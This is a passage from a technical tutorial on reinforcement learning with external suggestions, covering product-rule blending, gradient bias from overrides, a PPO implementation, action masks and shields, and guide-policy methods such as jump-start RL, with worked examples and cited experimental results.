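| Robot hand | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One hand, 2 fingers | 25% | 67% |
| One hand, 3 fingers | 20% | 51% |
| One hand, 5 fingers | 14% | 55% |
| Two hands, 5 fingers each | 33% | 43% |

The network therefore kept the skills it had learned with guidance after the guidance was withdrawn. Blending may not account for the whole gain, because the guidance also included an artificial force that held the object near its recorded path and faded on the same schedule. Tian and colleagues also tested the complete system, which gradually replaces the imitation reward with a reward for success, on real robotic hands. It succeeded in 26 of 50 trials with a two-fingered hand, 32 of 50 with a three-fingered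 hand and 35 of 50 with a five-fingered hand.

A fixed schedule lowers the suggestion's weight whether or not the network can manage without it. When Cao and colleagues tried this with AdaLam, training failed on the more complex tasks. Violations became frequent as the weight fell, and the network learned little from the resulting data. Waiting for a target score before lowering the weight, as in the basic method of Zhang and colleagues, avoids the most obvious version of this problem. However, that score measures the combined policy at the current weight, so it may be a poor predictor of performance at the next one.

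For discrete actions, a designer can fade a suggestion under the product rule by raising it to the power $w$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_L(a \mid s)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)^w.$$

A suggestion that favours one action over another by 49 to 1 at $w = 1$ favours it by 7 to 1 at $w = 0.5$ and has no effect at $w = 0$. A prohibition, which gives an action zero probability, stays fully in force until $w$ reaches zero and then disappears at once, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. To withdraw it gradually, the designer must first replace the zero with a small probability.

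### Why the network may fail alone

Training changes $\pi_L$ only as far as that raises the return of the combined policy $\pi$. The network can therefore keep assigning high probability to dangerous actions that the suggestion always blocks. In the earlier example, the network assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to going forward, left and right, and a prohibition on going forward changed these to 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

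Suppose the best action is left, and the robot trains until the combined policy turns left 99% of the time. The robot never goes forward, so the policy gradient of $\pi$ never changes the logit for forward. With one logit per action, the network's own probabilities after training are about 0.26 for forward, 0.74 for left and 0.01 for the third action. The robot never drives over the edge while the prohibition is in place, but it would do so about one time in four if the prohibition were removed.

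The suggestion also changes which states appear in the training data. If a controller turns the robot back whenever it drifts 10 centimetres from the centre line, the data contains almost nothing from 30 centimetres away. Once the controller is gone, a few small errors can take the robot that far. The network may respond badly there, and more training on the same data does not fix this.

A learned policy can do much worse alone than when combined with the controller, as Rana and colleagues found with their robots. Their networks had learned to choose complete actions. A network that learns corrections depends on the controller even more clearly, because its output makes sense only when added to the controller's action.

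### Testing with the suggestion on and off

To test whether the network depends on the suggestion, a designer can pause learning at regular intervals and run the same policy with and without the suggestion. Both sets of episodes should start from the same states, and the designer should record violations as well as returns. If the robot does well with the suggestion and badly without it, the network still depends on it. If the robot does better without it, the suggestion is reducing performance and the designer can lower $w$. Running the suggested policy by itself also shows how much the network contributes.

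Testing only at the current weight and at zero can miss problems in between. In the moon landing without the pioneer, trouble began at a weight of about 0.47, long before the suggestion was gone. In the obstacle example from the previous section, only the weights in between caused a collision. The designer should therefore also test the next planned weight before each reduction.

Detecting rare failures takes many episodes. If a policy falls in 1% of episodes, a designer must run about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. On a real robot, testing without the suggestion can cause the accidents that the suggestion prevents, so a designer would normally begin in simulation.

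The average weight $w$ is a poor substitute for testing the learned policy without the suggestion. If a controller takes over completely at 1% of time steps and does nothing at the others, the average $w$ is only 0.01, but removing the controller could cause a fall at each of those steps. Cao and colleagues report that AutoSafe's weight fell during training, but give no results with its controller switched off. Tian and colleagues tested their networks without the recorded actions.

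Poor performance without the suggestion matters less if the suggestion will still be available after training. AutoSafe's controller is a small matrix calculation that can stay on the machine permanently, so the network never has to operate without it. A person calling out instructions, or a recording of one particular movement, usually won't be available when the robot is in use, so the network has to perform well without the suggestion.

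## Training the combined policy with policy gradients and PPO

Whether a network can work well without the suggestion depends partly on how it was trained with the suggestion. As the first section explained, a policy-gradient update is valid only for actions drawn from the policy being updated. The robot draws its actions from the combined policy $\pi$, so the update must also use the log-probability under $\pi$. Using $\pi_L$ instead biases the gradient because it treats every action as if the network had chosen it alone.

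### The bias from unrecorded overrides

Suppose the robot chooses once between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 2. The network gives each action a probability of 0.5, and a mistaken suggestion of (0.9, 0.1) favours A. Under the product rule, the combined policy is also (0.9, 0.1), so the average reward is 1.1.

The derivative of $\log \pi_L$ with respect to A's logit is 0.5 if the robot took A and −0.5 if it took B. A program that ignores the suggestion therefore changes A's logit, on average, in proportion to

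$$0.9 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 2 \times (-0.5) = +0.35.$$

The true derivative of the average reward is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times (1-2) = -0.09$, because raising A's logit shifts probability from the better action to the worse one. The biased update has the wrong sign throughout training. The suggestion multiplies the odds of A by nine, while B's reward is only twice A's, so the network ends up always choosing A.

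Taking the logarithm of the product rule shows where the error comes from:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi_L(a \mid s) + \log \pi_H(a \mid s) - \log Z(s), \qquad Z(s) = \sum_b \pi_L(b \mid s)\,\pi_H(b \mid s).$$

Training does not change $\pi_H$, so the gradients of $\log \pi_L$ and $\log \pi$ differ only by $\nabla \log Z(s)$, which is the same for every action. With raw returns, using $\log \pi_L$ in place of $\log \pi$ therefore causes an average error of $V(s)\,\nabla \log Z(s)$ in each state, where $V(s)$ is the state's value under $\pi$. Since $Z(s)$ is large when the two policies favour the same actions, this error moves the network towards the suggestion where returns are positive and away from it where they are negative, regardless of whether the suggestion is good. In the example, the error is $1.1 \times 0.4 = 0.44$, which changes the update from −0.09 to +0.35.

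PPO's use of advantages makes this error smaller than it would be with raw returns. If the critic's value for the state is exact, the advantages there average zero and the extra term cancels. But a critic is rarely exact during training. If it estimated the value as 0.8 instead of 1.1, the remaining error would be $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, still enough to reverse the update. The cancellation also holds only for the product rule, and only for the first gradient step on each batch. On later steps, the update depends on PPO's probability ratio, and a ratio computed from $\pi_L$ measures the change in the learned policy instead of the combined one.

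### Differentiating the combined policy

In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier and colleagues remove the bias by using the log-probability of the combined policy in the loss. With softmax logits $z$, the derivative has a simple form. Only two terms of $\log \pi(a)$ depend on the logits:

$$\log \pi(a) = z_a + \log \pi_H(a) - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}\,\pi_H(b).$$

The first contributes 1 if $k$ is the executed action and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the last is the combined probability of $k$, so

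$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_k} = \mathbb{1}[a = k] - \pi(k).$$

This is the ordinary softmax derivative with $\pi$ in place of $\pi_L$. For a network at (0.5, 0.5), the derivatives with respect to A's logit are:

| Suggestion | Combined policy | After taking A | After taking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Soft: (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.1 | −0.9 |
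| Directive: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | cannot happen |

The network gets little credit for an action that the suggestion already made likely, and much more for one taken against the suggestion. The average update with the soft suggestion is now $0.9 \times 1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 2 \times (-0.9) = -0.09$, which is correct.

Plisnier and colleagues work out the gradient for the two extreme cases, a uniform suggestion and a directive, and leave other suggestions to their experiments. A uniform suggestion gives the ordinary policy gradient. A directive gives a gradient of zero, so they conclude that a backup policy can cover large parts of the environment without impairing learning elsewhere. Their claim that a directive stops $\pi_L$ from changing in the states it covers is too strong for a network with shared parameters, because updates from other states can still change it there. Rewards collected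 under a directive also count towards the returns of earlier actions, which is how the learner in the two-state example came to avoid the second state. Steps drop out of the gradient in the same way when a fixed controller takes over outside a safe region. For this case, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) prove in *SafeExplorer* that leaving those steps out of the update does not bias the gradient.

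Prohibitions are common in game-playing systems, where programmers call them action masks. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proves that differentiating through a mask gives a valid policy gradient for the masked policy. In the paper's example, four actions have equal logits, the robot takes the first and the reward is 1. Without a mask, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the rules forbid the third action, the gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33).

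According to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026), a network trained without a mask learns to avoid an action in states where it is invalid, and shared features carry this avoidance to unvisited states where the action is valid. For example, if the table robot learns not to go north at the northern edge, it could become less likely to go north in the middle. A mask prevents this because it makes the gradient for the forbidden action zero, so training at the edge doesn't teach the network to avoid going north.

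The drawback, as the previous section showed, is that the network never learns to avoid the forbidden action by itself. To measure this, Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a small strategy game, with a mask on the choice of which unit to command. All of the agents reached a return of 40. When they removed the mask after training, the average return fell to 34 on a 4-by-4 map and 17 on a 24-by-24 map. On the larger map, the agents selected a nonexistent unit about 150 times per episode of at most 200 steps.

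The same derivative applies if a program estimates how safe each action is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) multiply each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale. In their driving example, a sensor gives an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90% chance of a crash if the car accelerates into one. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$, which replaces $\pi_H$ for that action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes that a policy reweighted like this can be used in any policy-gradient method, including PPO.

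### Averages and replaced actions

If the program averages the probabilities instead, $\pi = w\,\pi_H + (1-w)\,\pi_L$, only the second term depends on the network. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\nabla \log \pi(a) = \frac{(1-w)\,\nabla \pi_L(a)}{\pi(a)} = \frac{(1-w)\,\pi_L(a)}{\pi(a)}\,\nabla \log \pi_L(a).$$

The fraction is the probability that the executed action came from the network rather than the suggestion. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to forward, left and right, the suggestion assigns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and $w = 0.5$, then the fraction is 0.86 for forward, 0.60 for left and 0.125 for right. A right turn probably came from the suggestion, so it changes the network little.

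A program that tosses a coin can instead record the result and use only the steps where the network chose. The gradient is the same on average but noisier, because the coin adds randomness that the fraction averages out. Some noise remains even with the fraction. He et al. note that estimates based on log-probabilities often have high variance, and propose a less noisy alternative for mixtures of policies. Their method has to differentiate a learned estimate of each action's value, which PPO's critic does not provide because it estimates only the values of states.

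If training also adjusts $w$, as in BlendRL, the update uses the derivative of $\log \pi(a)$ with respect to $w$, which is $(\pi_H(a) - \pi_L(a))/\pi(a)$. In the example this is 1.5 for a right turn and −1.4 for going forward. When the advantage is positive, a right turn therefore raises the weight of the suggestion and a move forward lowers it.

Many safety systems instead let the network propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes four ways to record such a step: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalized proposal and the executed action. The survey recommends the proposed action for on-policy learning, because the network sampled it, and considers the executed action a better fit for off-policy learning. Recording the proposed action treats the override as part of the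 environment. If the robot proposes north and the system makes it go south, the program records that "north" led one square south. Ordinary PPO can learn from this without bias.

The drawback is a weaker learning signal. Cao and colleagues point out that different unsafe proposals all lead to the same executed action, which makes it harder for a critic to learn how the values of actions differ. If a directive replaces every proposal, the recorded proposals have no effect on what follows. Their contributions to the gradient average to zero but add noise, whereas differentiating the combined policy gives exactly zero every time. Recording the executed action with its probability under $\pi_L$ mixes the two methods and is a serious mistake, because it brings back the bias.

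### A PPO implementation

For discrete actions and the product rule, PPO needs only a few changes:

```
repeat
    # collect a batch with the combined policy
    for each step t
        h[t]        = suggested probabilities in state s[t]
        logp        = log_softmax(network(s[t]) + log(h[t]))
        a[t]        = sample from exp(logp)
        logp_old[t] = logp[a[t]]
        r[t]        = reward after executing a[t]
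        store s[t], h[t], a[t], logp_old[t], r[t]

    # the rewards include the effects of the suggestion
    compute advantages A and value targets R from r and the critic V

    # update on the stored batch
    for each pass and each minibatch
        logp_new    = log_softmax(network(s) + log(h))
        ratio       = exp(logp_new[a] - logp_old)
        policy_loss = -mean(min(ratio * A,
                                clip(ratio, 1 - eps, 1 + eps) * A))
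        critic_loss = mean((V(s) - R)^2)
        entropy     = -mean(sum(exp(logp_new) * logp_new))
        minimize policy_loss + c * critic_loss - beta * entropy
```

Two details of the code are easy to get wrong. The program stores the row $h$ because the suggestion may have changed by the time of the update. A person may have left, a schedule may have lowered the weight, or the rules may include random choices. If the program recomputed the suggestion and got a different row, the ratio would differ from 1 before the network had changed. The second detail is the logarithm of a zero probability, because the entropy calculation then multiplies zero by minus infinity, which is undefined. Huang and Ontañón avoid this by using a large negative number such as −100,000,000.

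The critic trains on the returns of $\pi$, so its values include the effects of future suggestions. A square beside the edge has a high value if a backup policy will keep the robot on the table. If a person is present only some of the time, the same square has two values. A designer can give the critic $h$ as an extra input so that it can distinguish the two situations.

Both probabilities in the ratio come from the combined policy. Suppose one update moves $\pi_L$ from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) while the suggestion stays at (0.9, 0.1). The combined policy moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.931, 0.069):

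| | Ratio from $\pi_L$ | Ratio from $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Action B | 0.80 | 0.69 |

With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, both actions would be exactly at the limit if the ratio were computed from $\pi_L$. In the policy the robot follows, however, A's probability has barely changed, while B's ratio is well past the limit. Using $\pi_L$ would restrict harmless changes to A and let B change too much.

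Clipping also affects how quickly the learner can overrule a suggestion. Once the combined probability of an action with a positive advantage has grown by 20% within a batch, that action contributes no further gradient. If the suggestion is wrong and B starts at 0.1, B needs nine batches at that rate to reach 0.5. If a stronger suggestion of 99 to 1 starts B at 0.01, it needs 22. These figures assume that the robot samples B often enough to learn from it in every batch, and that no single step overshoots the limit. The upper limit never applies to A in the example, because a probability of 0.9 cannot grow by more than about 11%.

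### The entropy bonus

PPO programs often add an entropy bonus, with a small coefficient $\beta$, to keep the policy from settling on one action too early. In the code above, the bonus applies to the combined policy, and it gradually cancels a soft suggestion wherever following it doesn't increase the reward. If actions A and B give the same reward, the bonus is largest when $\pi = (0.5, 0.5)$. To produce that combined policy, the network learns (0.1, 0.9), the reverse of the suggestion.

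For a single decision with rewards $r(a)$, the policy that maximizes the average reward plus the bonus is

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{\,r(a)/\beta},$$

and the suggestion does not appear in it. Huang and Ontañón used $\beta = 0.01$. At this value, A would have to pay at least $0.01 \times \ln 9 = 0.022$ more than B for the combined policy to keep favouring it by 9 to 1. The soft suggestion then affects only the route that learning takes.

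A designer can apply the bonus to $\pi_L$ instead. This pushes the network towards equal probabilities and so the combined policy towards the suggestion, which remains the default where the rewards don't favour any action. However, it also raises the probability that $\pi_L$ gives to forbidden actions that would otherwise be unlikely. This is harmless during training while the prohibition is in place, but it makes removing the prohibition later more dangerous. The bonus on $\pi$ therefore suits a suggestion meant only to guide early exploration, while the bonus on $\pi_L$ suits one that expresses a lasting preference.

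### Averaged actions in continuous control

With a convex combination of actions, $a = (1-w)\,a_L + w\,a_H$, PPO needs even less change. For a single continuous action, the density of the executed action is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{1-w}\,\pi_L\!\left(\frac{a - w\,a_H}{1-w}\,\middle|\; s\right) = \frac{\pi_L(a_L \mid s)}{1-w}.$$

As long as $w$ is below 1 and neither $w$ nor $a_H$ has trained parameters, the factor $1/(1-w)$ is the same before and after the update. It cancels in the ratio:

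$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)} = \frac{\pi_{L,\text{new}}(a_L \mid s)}{\pi_{L,\text{old}}(a_L \mid s)}.$$

The program can therefore store the network's own sample $a_L$ and run ordinary PPO on it. This also works for residual learning, where adding $a_H$ only shifts the density.

Storing the wrong action can reverse the direction of an update, as the turning robot from the earlier section shows. Its network has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the controller outputs −0.2 and $w = 0.6$. The network samples 1.3, so the robot turns at 0.40. Suppose an update then raises the network's mean to 1.1. The ratio is 1.11, whether computed from the network's sample or from the combined density, so the action has become more likely. If the program had stored 0.40 and treated it as the network's sample, the ratio would be 0.77, and after a successful turn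 the program would lower the network's mean instead of raising it.

As $w$ approaches 1, the network's sample has less effect on the outcome. At $w = 0.9$, a change in $a_L$ changes the executed action by only a tenth as much, while the random variation in returns from other causes stays the same. At $w = 1$, the sample has no effect, so the step adds only noise to the gradient and the program should leave it out.

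Training the weight requires the full density of the executed action, because changing $w$ changes both the mean and the spread of that action. This can be unstable near $w = 1$. For the same robot at $w = 0.98$, the executed action has a mean of −0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Lowering $w$ to 0.97 moves the mean by 0.012 and increases the standard deviation to 0.015. The ratio for the old mean action then drops to 0.48, far outside PPO's limits. In AutoSafe, Cao and colleagues trained the weight with SAC, which passes the gradient through the executed action and needs no such ratio. Their results are therefore not evidence that a trained weight works with PPO.

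If the program multiplies two Gaussians, it uses the product's mean $\mu$ and variance in both the numerator and denominator of the PPO ratio. With fixed variances, the derivative of the log-probability of the executed action $a$ with respect to the network's mean is $(a - \mu)/\sigma_L^2$, where $\sigma_L^2$ is the network's variance. The only difference from ordinary training is that the program compares $a$ with the combined mean instead of the network's own.

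### Experiments with and without the correction

Plisnier and colleagues tested the corrected gradient on a simulated robot that must dock at a charging station in the middle of a square table 1 unit wide. The robot can move forward 0.005 units or turn 0.1 radians left or right, so even a direct route takes about a hundred moves. It receives a reward of 100 for docking, which requires the right orientation, and -50 for falling off the table. Episodes last at most 2,000 steps.

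The advice came from two simple rules, both expressed as directives. A backup policy made the robot turn whenever it was too close to an edge and facing it, and a heuristic turned the robot to the correct angle near the charger. Plisnier and colleagues compared three learners:

- a policy-gradient learner with the advice built into its policy, as in the derivation above,
- an ordinary policy-gradient learner whose actions the same advice overrode, with the gradient computed from $\pi_L$ alone,
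- an ordinary policy-gradient learner without advice.

The first learned fastest and reached the best performance, and the learner without advice made slow progress. The first two received the same advice and differed only in their gradients, so the comparison isolates the effect of the correction. The ordinary learner also used raw returns, which do nothing to reduce the bias. After a successful episode, its updates made the network imitate the forced turns. After a fall, they made the network avoid those turns, even if the turns had nothing to do with the fall. Plisnier and colleagues show the results only as learning curves. They report eight runs for another experiment on the same table but don't say how many runs this one used, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

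In that other experiment, the suggestion came from a second learner, Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that estimates action values with a neural network. A softmax turned these estimates into probabilities, which the program multiplied by the policy-gradient learner's probabilities. This combination learned from far fewer episodes than PPO, both on the table and in a grid of five rooms. The experiment used PPO only for comparison, so it doesn't show how PPO performs when training a combined policy.

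The transfer test used the same grid, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, each move gives a reward of −1, and the best route takes 35 moves. As described earlier, a new learner advised by a softened old policy adapted well after two doors moved, while the old policy struggled when it continued training. The derivative $\mathbb{1}[a=k] - \pi(k)$ helps explain this. When a policy takes a move that it had given probability 0.99, that move's logit changes by only 0.01 times the return. The new learner starts with a probability of about 0.40 for the old move, so the factor is 0.60, and it learns much faster that a familiar move now leads into a wall.

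The evidence on PPO itself is mixed. Plisnier and colleagues saw it diverge under overrides in the unpublished tests mentioned in the first section. Huang and Ontañón got a milder result in their strategy game when they sampled from the masked policy and computed PPO's update from the unmasked one. They trained four runs of 500,000 steps for each setting. The table gives the final return and the share of training that the agents needed to reach a return of 40:

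| Map | Return, correct gradient | Return, uncorrected | Time, correct gradient | Time, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 60 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 40 | 11% | 14% |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 40 | 11% | 31% |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 38.5 | 18% | 49% |

The uncorrected version did not collapse, and on the smallest map it learned to fetch extra resources from the far side. But it became much slower as the maps grew, and its policy changed far more between updates than in any other setting. The critic may have prevented a collapse, because a mask is a case of the product rule, where accurate advantages cancel most of the bias. Forcing actions to which the network gives very low probability could cause more trouble, as in the tests that Plisnier and colleagues mention, but without their data this is a guess.

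Yang and colleagues compared their method with a baseline whose shield rejects unsafe actions until the network samples a safe one. The baseline then updates $\pi_L$ as if the shield did not exist. They used two versions each of three simple games, with five runs of 600,000 steps. With perfect sensors, their method had 26% fewer violations than the baseline and a return about 5% higher. Some of this gain came from its added penalty for unsafe policies, since the full method had 11% fewer violations than a version with the corrected gradient alone. In the car-racing game, the baseline had 18% more violations than PPO without any shield. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sensors that ignored the car's momentum, and correcting the gradient would not fix that fault in the suggestion.

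## Effects on exploration and sample efficiency

A suggestion changes which states the robot visits, so it also affects *sample efficiency*, or how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

### Ten correct choices

Suppose a task consists of ten choices between two options. Ten correct choices earn a reward of 1, and any mistake ends the episode with nothing. An untrained network picks at random, so it succeeds once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ tries on average. Under the product rule, an untrained network leaves the suggestion unchanged, so the wait for the first success depends only on the suggestion. In the table, a soft suggestion gives its favoured option a probability of 0.9:

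| Suggestion | Chance of success | Average tries to first success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| Soft, favours the right option at every step | 35% | 3 |
| Soft, silent at one step | 19% | 5 |
| Soft, misleads at one step | 3.9% | 26 |
| Soft, misleads at three steps | 0.05% | 2,091 |
| Directive, wrong at one step | 0 | never |

Without a suggestion, the robot faces the tenth choice in one episode out of 512. With the best soft suggestion it does so in 39% of episodes, so it collects far more data about the end of the task. This matters especially for PPO, because it learns from one batch at a time. In a batch of 100 episodes, random play has a 91% chance of producing no success, in which case every return is zero and the network has nothing to learn from. With a suggestion that is wrong at one step, the chance of a batch with no success is only 2%.

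A sharper suggestion can make success less likely. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and the suggestion gives probability $p$ to the right option at nine steps and to the wrong one at the other. The chance of success is then $p^9(1-p)$, which peaks at 3.9% when $p = 0.9$ and falls to 1.2% at $p = 0.7$ and 0.9% at $p = 0.99$. The best value of $p$ in this task equals the share of steps at which the person is right.

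### Policy reuse

A designer can also let the suggested policy, often called a *guide*, act mainly at the start of an episode and leave the rest to the learner. Fernández and Veloso do this gradually. At step $h$ of each episode, their learner follows the guide with probability

$$w_h = 0.95^{\,h-1}.$$

When the guide does not choose the action, the learner follows its own policy with probability $1-w_h$ and acts at random with probability $w_h$. At the 14th step, the guide makes 51% of the choices, the learner's own policy makes 24%, and the remaining 25% are random. By the 50th step, the guide's share is 8%. The schedule restarts with every episode, so the guide's share at a given step stays the same however good the learner becomes. The method needs an off-policy learner such as Q-learning.

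Fernández and Veloso tested policy reuse in a simulated office of 24 by 21 squares, with ten runs per setting. The guides were policies the robot had learned earlier for other goals. Reaching the new goal earned 1, discounted by 5% per step, so a robot that always arrived in about 31 steps would score 0.2. When the guide's goal was in the same room as the new one, the average score over all episodes so far passed 0.15 within 100 episodes and reached about 0.2 after 400. With guides for very different goals, the average stayed below 0.05, worse than learning from scratch.

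Part of that loss may come from how performance is measured. The guide controls the start of every episode, so a poor guide lowers the score during training even if the learner's own policy is good.

A second algorithm lets the learner find out which of several guides help. The learner tracks its average score $W_j$ with each guide $j$, and the score of its own policy. At the start of each episode, it chooses among them with probabilities proportional to $e^{\tau W_j}$, where $\tau$ grows by 0.05 per episode. After 500 episodes $\tau$ is 25, so a guide that scores 0.1 more than another is about 12 times as likely to be chosen. When no guide was useful, the learner did about as well as a greedy learner without guides.

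### Jump-start reinforcement learning

Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, use a single handover per episode and move it earlier as the learner improves:

1. Set $h$ to the number of steps that the guide takes on average to complete the task.
2. In each episode, let the guide act for the first $h$ steps and the learner for the rest.
3. Train the learner on the resulting data.
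4. When the two together reach a target performance, reduce $h$. Continue until $h = 0$ and the learner acts alone.

In the ten-choice task, a perfect guide could make the first nine choices and leave the learner to guess the tenth, which takes two tries on average. The guide then makes only the first eight choices, and the learner guesses the ninth and repeats the tenth, which it already knows. At this rate, the learner can do the whole task after about 20 tries instead of 1,024.

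If the guide always gets the fifth choice wrong, no episode succeeds while the guide makes five or more choices, so performance never reaches the target and $h$ never falls. Uchendu and colleagues also tested a version that avoids this problem by drawing $h$ at random for each episode. If $h$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, the learner makes the fifth choice in half of the episodes. With an untrained learner, about one episode in 330 then succeeds.

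The theoretical case for a guide starts from a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons. In a task much like the ten choices, a learner that starts with all its value estimates at zero and explores by occasional random actions needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Uchendu and colleagues prove that a guide can make this growth polynomial, provided it visits the states that the best policy visits. Write $d_h^{\pi^*}(s)$ for the probability that the best policy is in state $s$ at step $h$, and $d_h^{\pi_H}(s)$ for the guide's probability. The coverage assumption is that for some finite $C$,

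$$\frac{d_h^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_h^{\pi_H}(s)} \le C \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } h.$$

In the ten-choice task, $C$ is 1 for a perfect guide, 2.6 for one that is right with probability 0.9 at each step, and 512 for a random one. A guide that always gets the fifth choice wrong never reaches the sixth, so no finite $C$ exists. However, a guide that is wrong only at the tenth choice still has $C = 1$, because the assumption requires the guide to reach the good states but not to choose the right actions in them.

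For a task with $N$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the learner's shortfall in expected return after $T$ samples is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\,N^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}A}{T^{1/2}}.$$

If $N$ doubles and the other quantities stay the same, keeping the same shortfall therefore takes at most 32 times as many samples. By contrast, doubling the ten choices to twenty raises the average number of tries needed under random play from 1,024 to more than a million. The proof is for a simplified algorithm that explores only on the first step after the handover, so it does not directly cover PPO with a guide.

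### Results with off-policy learners

Uchendu and colleagues combined the method with IQL, an off-policy algorithm that can learn from recorded data. IQL first trained a guide on recordings, and a new learner then practised with that guide for a million steps. The comparison is ordinary IQL, which trained on the same recordings and then practised for the same number of steps. The table gives average scores over 20 runs:

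| Task | Recorded steps | IQL alone | Guide, falling $h$ | Guide, random $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 10,000 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 56.2 |
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 1,000,000 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 100,000 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 17.7 |
| Robot hand opening a door | 100,000 | 50.2 | 28.5 | 24.3 |

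The guide helped most in the mazes when recordings were scarce, but it made the result worse in the door task with the full set of recordings.

A guide policy can help a learner even if it usually fails at the task. In a simulated grasping task, a policy trained to imitate 20 demonstrations picked up an object 19% of the time. QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning, never succeeded with only those demonstrations in its memory, but it reached 91% when the imitation policy guided it. When the arm had to pick up one particular object, imitation succeeded 5% of the time, QT-Opt 29%, and QT-Opt with the guide 54%. These figures are averages over three runs. With 20,000 demonstrations of the easier task, imitation alone reached 92%, which left little room for improvement, and the guided learner reached 95%.

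### PPO with a poor guide

An on-policy learner can also use a jump start if it trains only on its own steps after the handover, because the guide then affects only the state in which the learner starts.

The difficulty comes from changing $h$. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO to land a simulated rocket from a height of 2 kilometres. If $h$ is reduced in stages, each stage can start the learner at heights and speeds it has never seen, and PPO keeps no old data that would make the change less abrupt. Jiang and colleagues considered the staged version incompatible with on-policy learning and did not test it. Drawing $h$ from a fixed range keeps the mix of starting states constant, but the learner then seldom practises from the real start.

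One solution is to draw $h$ at random between zero and an upper limit, and to lower the limit slowly. After each batch, the limit falls by 1/1,500 of its original value if the recent success rate is at least 30%. The old and new starting states therefore overlap almost completely, and by the end the learner always starts from the real beginning.

The guide was a conventional controller that landed within the required limits 8% of the time. In three runs per method, PPO without a guide failed to learn. PPO with a fixed range for $h$ improved at first and then stalled, while the version with the falling limit reached a high success rate in every run. Jiang and colleagues then used the trained policy as the guide for another learner that also had to keep its engine commands smooth. That learner succeeded in 97% of a million simulated landings.

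Besides using the guide, the program gave partial rewards for landings that missed the limits and ended episodes early when a safe landing had become impossible. PPO failed with the same rewards but no guide, so the guide was probably essential. However, the results do not show that it would have been enough by itself.

### Trusting a guide only in some states

Someone who knows how to handle one part of a task can supply a guide for that part. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Local Guides*, Daoudi, Robu and colleagues (2023) assign the guide a confidence between 0 and 1 in each state. The simplest method follows the guide wherever its confidence is above a threshold. The agent then behaves safely from the start, but it can never correct a bad guide. Using the guide in the reward or the policy update allows corrections, but doesn't provide good early behaviour or safety. Their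 method lets the learner modify the guide's action with a learned perturbation. They report that it improved learning in all their tests, particularly early on.

The person may not know where the guide is reliable. García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead base the decision on how familiar the state is to the learner. Their program remembers states along with the action to take in each, and measures the distance $d$ from the current state to the nearest remembered one. It follows the guide with probability

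$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(d/\theta - 1) - 1}},$$

where $\theta$ is a typical distance between states in the guide's own runs and $k$ sets how sharply trust shifts to the guide. With $k = 6$, $w$ is 0.01 in a remembered state, 0.12 at half of $\theta$, 0.73 at $\theta$ and 0.98 at one and a half times $\theta$. An earlier version called on the guide only beyond $\theta$, which could be too late to prevent an accident.

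García and Fernández tested the rule on a simulated helicopter that had to hover in wind, in ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. The memory started empty, so the guide initially flew the helicopter alone. The helicopter never crashed with $k$ at 1, 3 or 6, but values below 6 made the learner so cautious that its final performance suffered. At $k = 12$, the helicopter sometimes crashed. A business simulation, with bankruptcies in place of crashes, showed the same pattern.

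The learner's performance still depended on the quality of the guide. In the helicopter task, the learner became nearly optimal with a guide that crashed occasionally, but ended up far worse with one that crashed constantly, although it crashed less often than that guide.

### Priors learned from earlier tasks

A robot that has solved several tasks in the same place can work out which actions are bad in all of them. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the action values $Q_i$ that the robot learned in each earlier task $i$. They score how undesirable an action is by

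$$u_i(s,a) = \left|\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \max_b Q_i(s,b)}{\max_b Q_i(s,b)}\right|.$$

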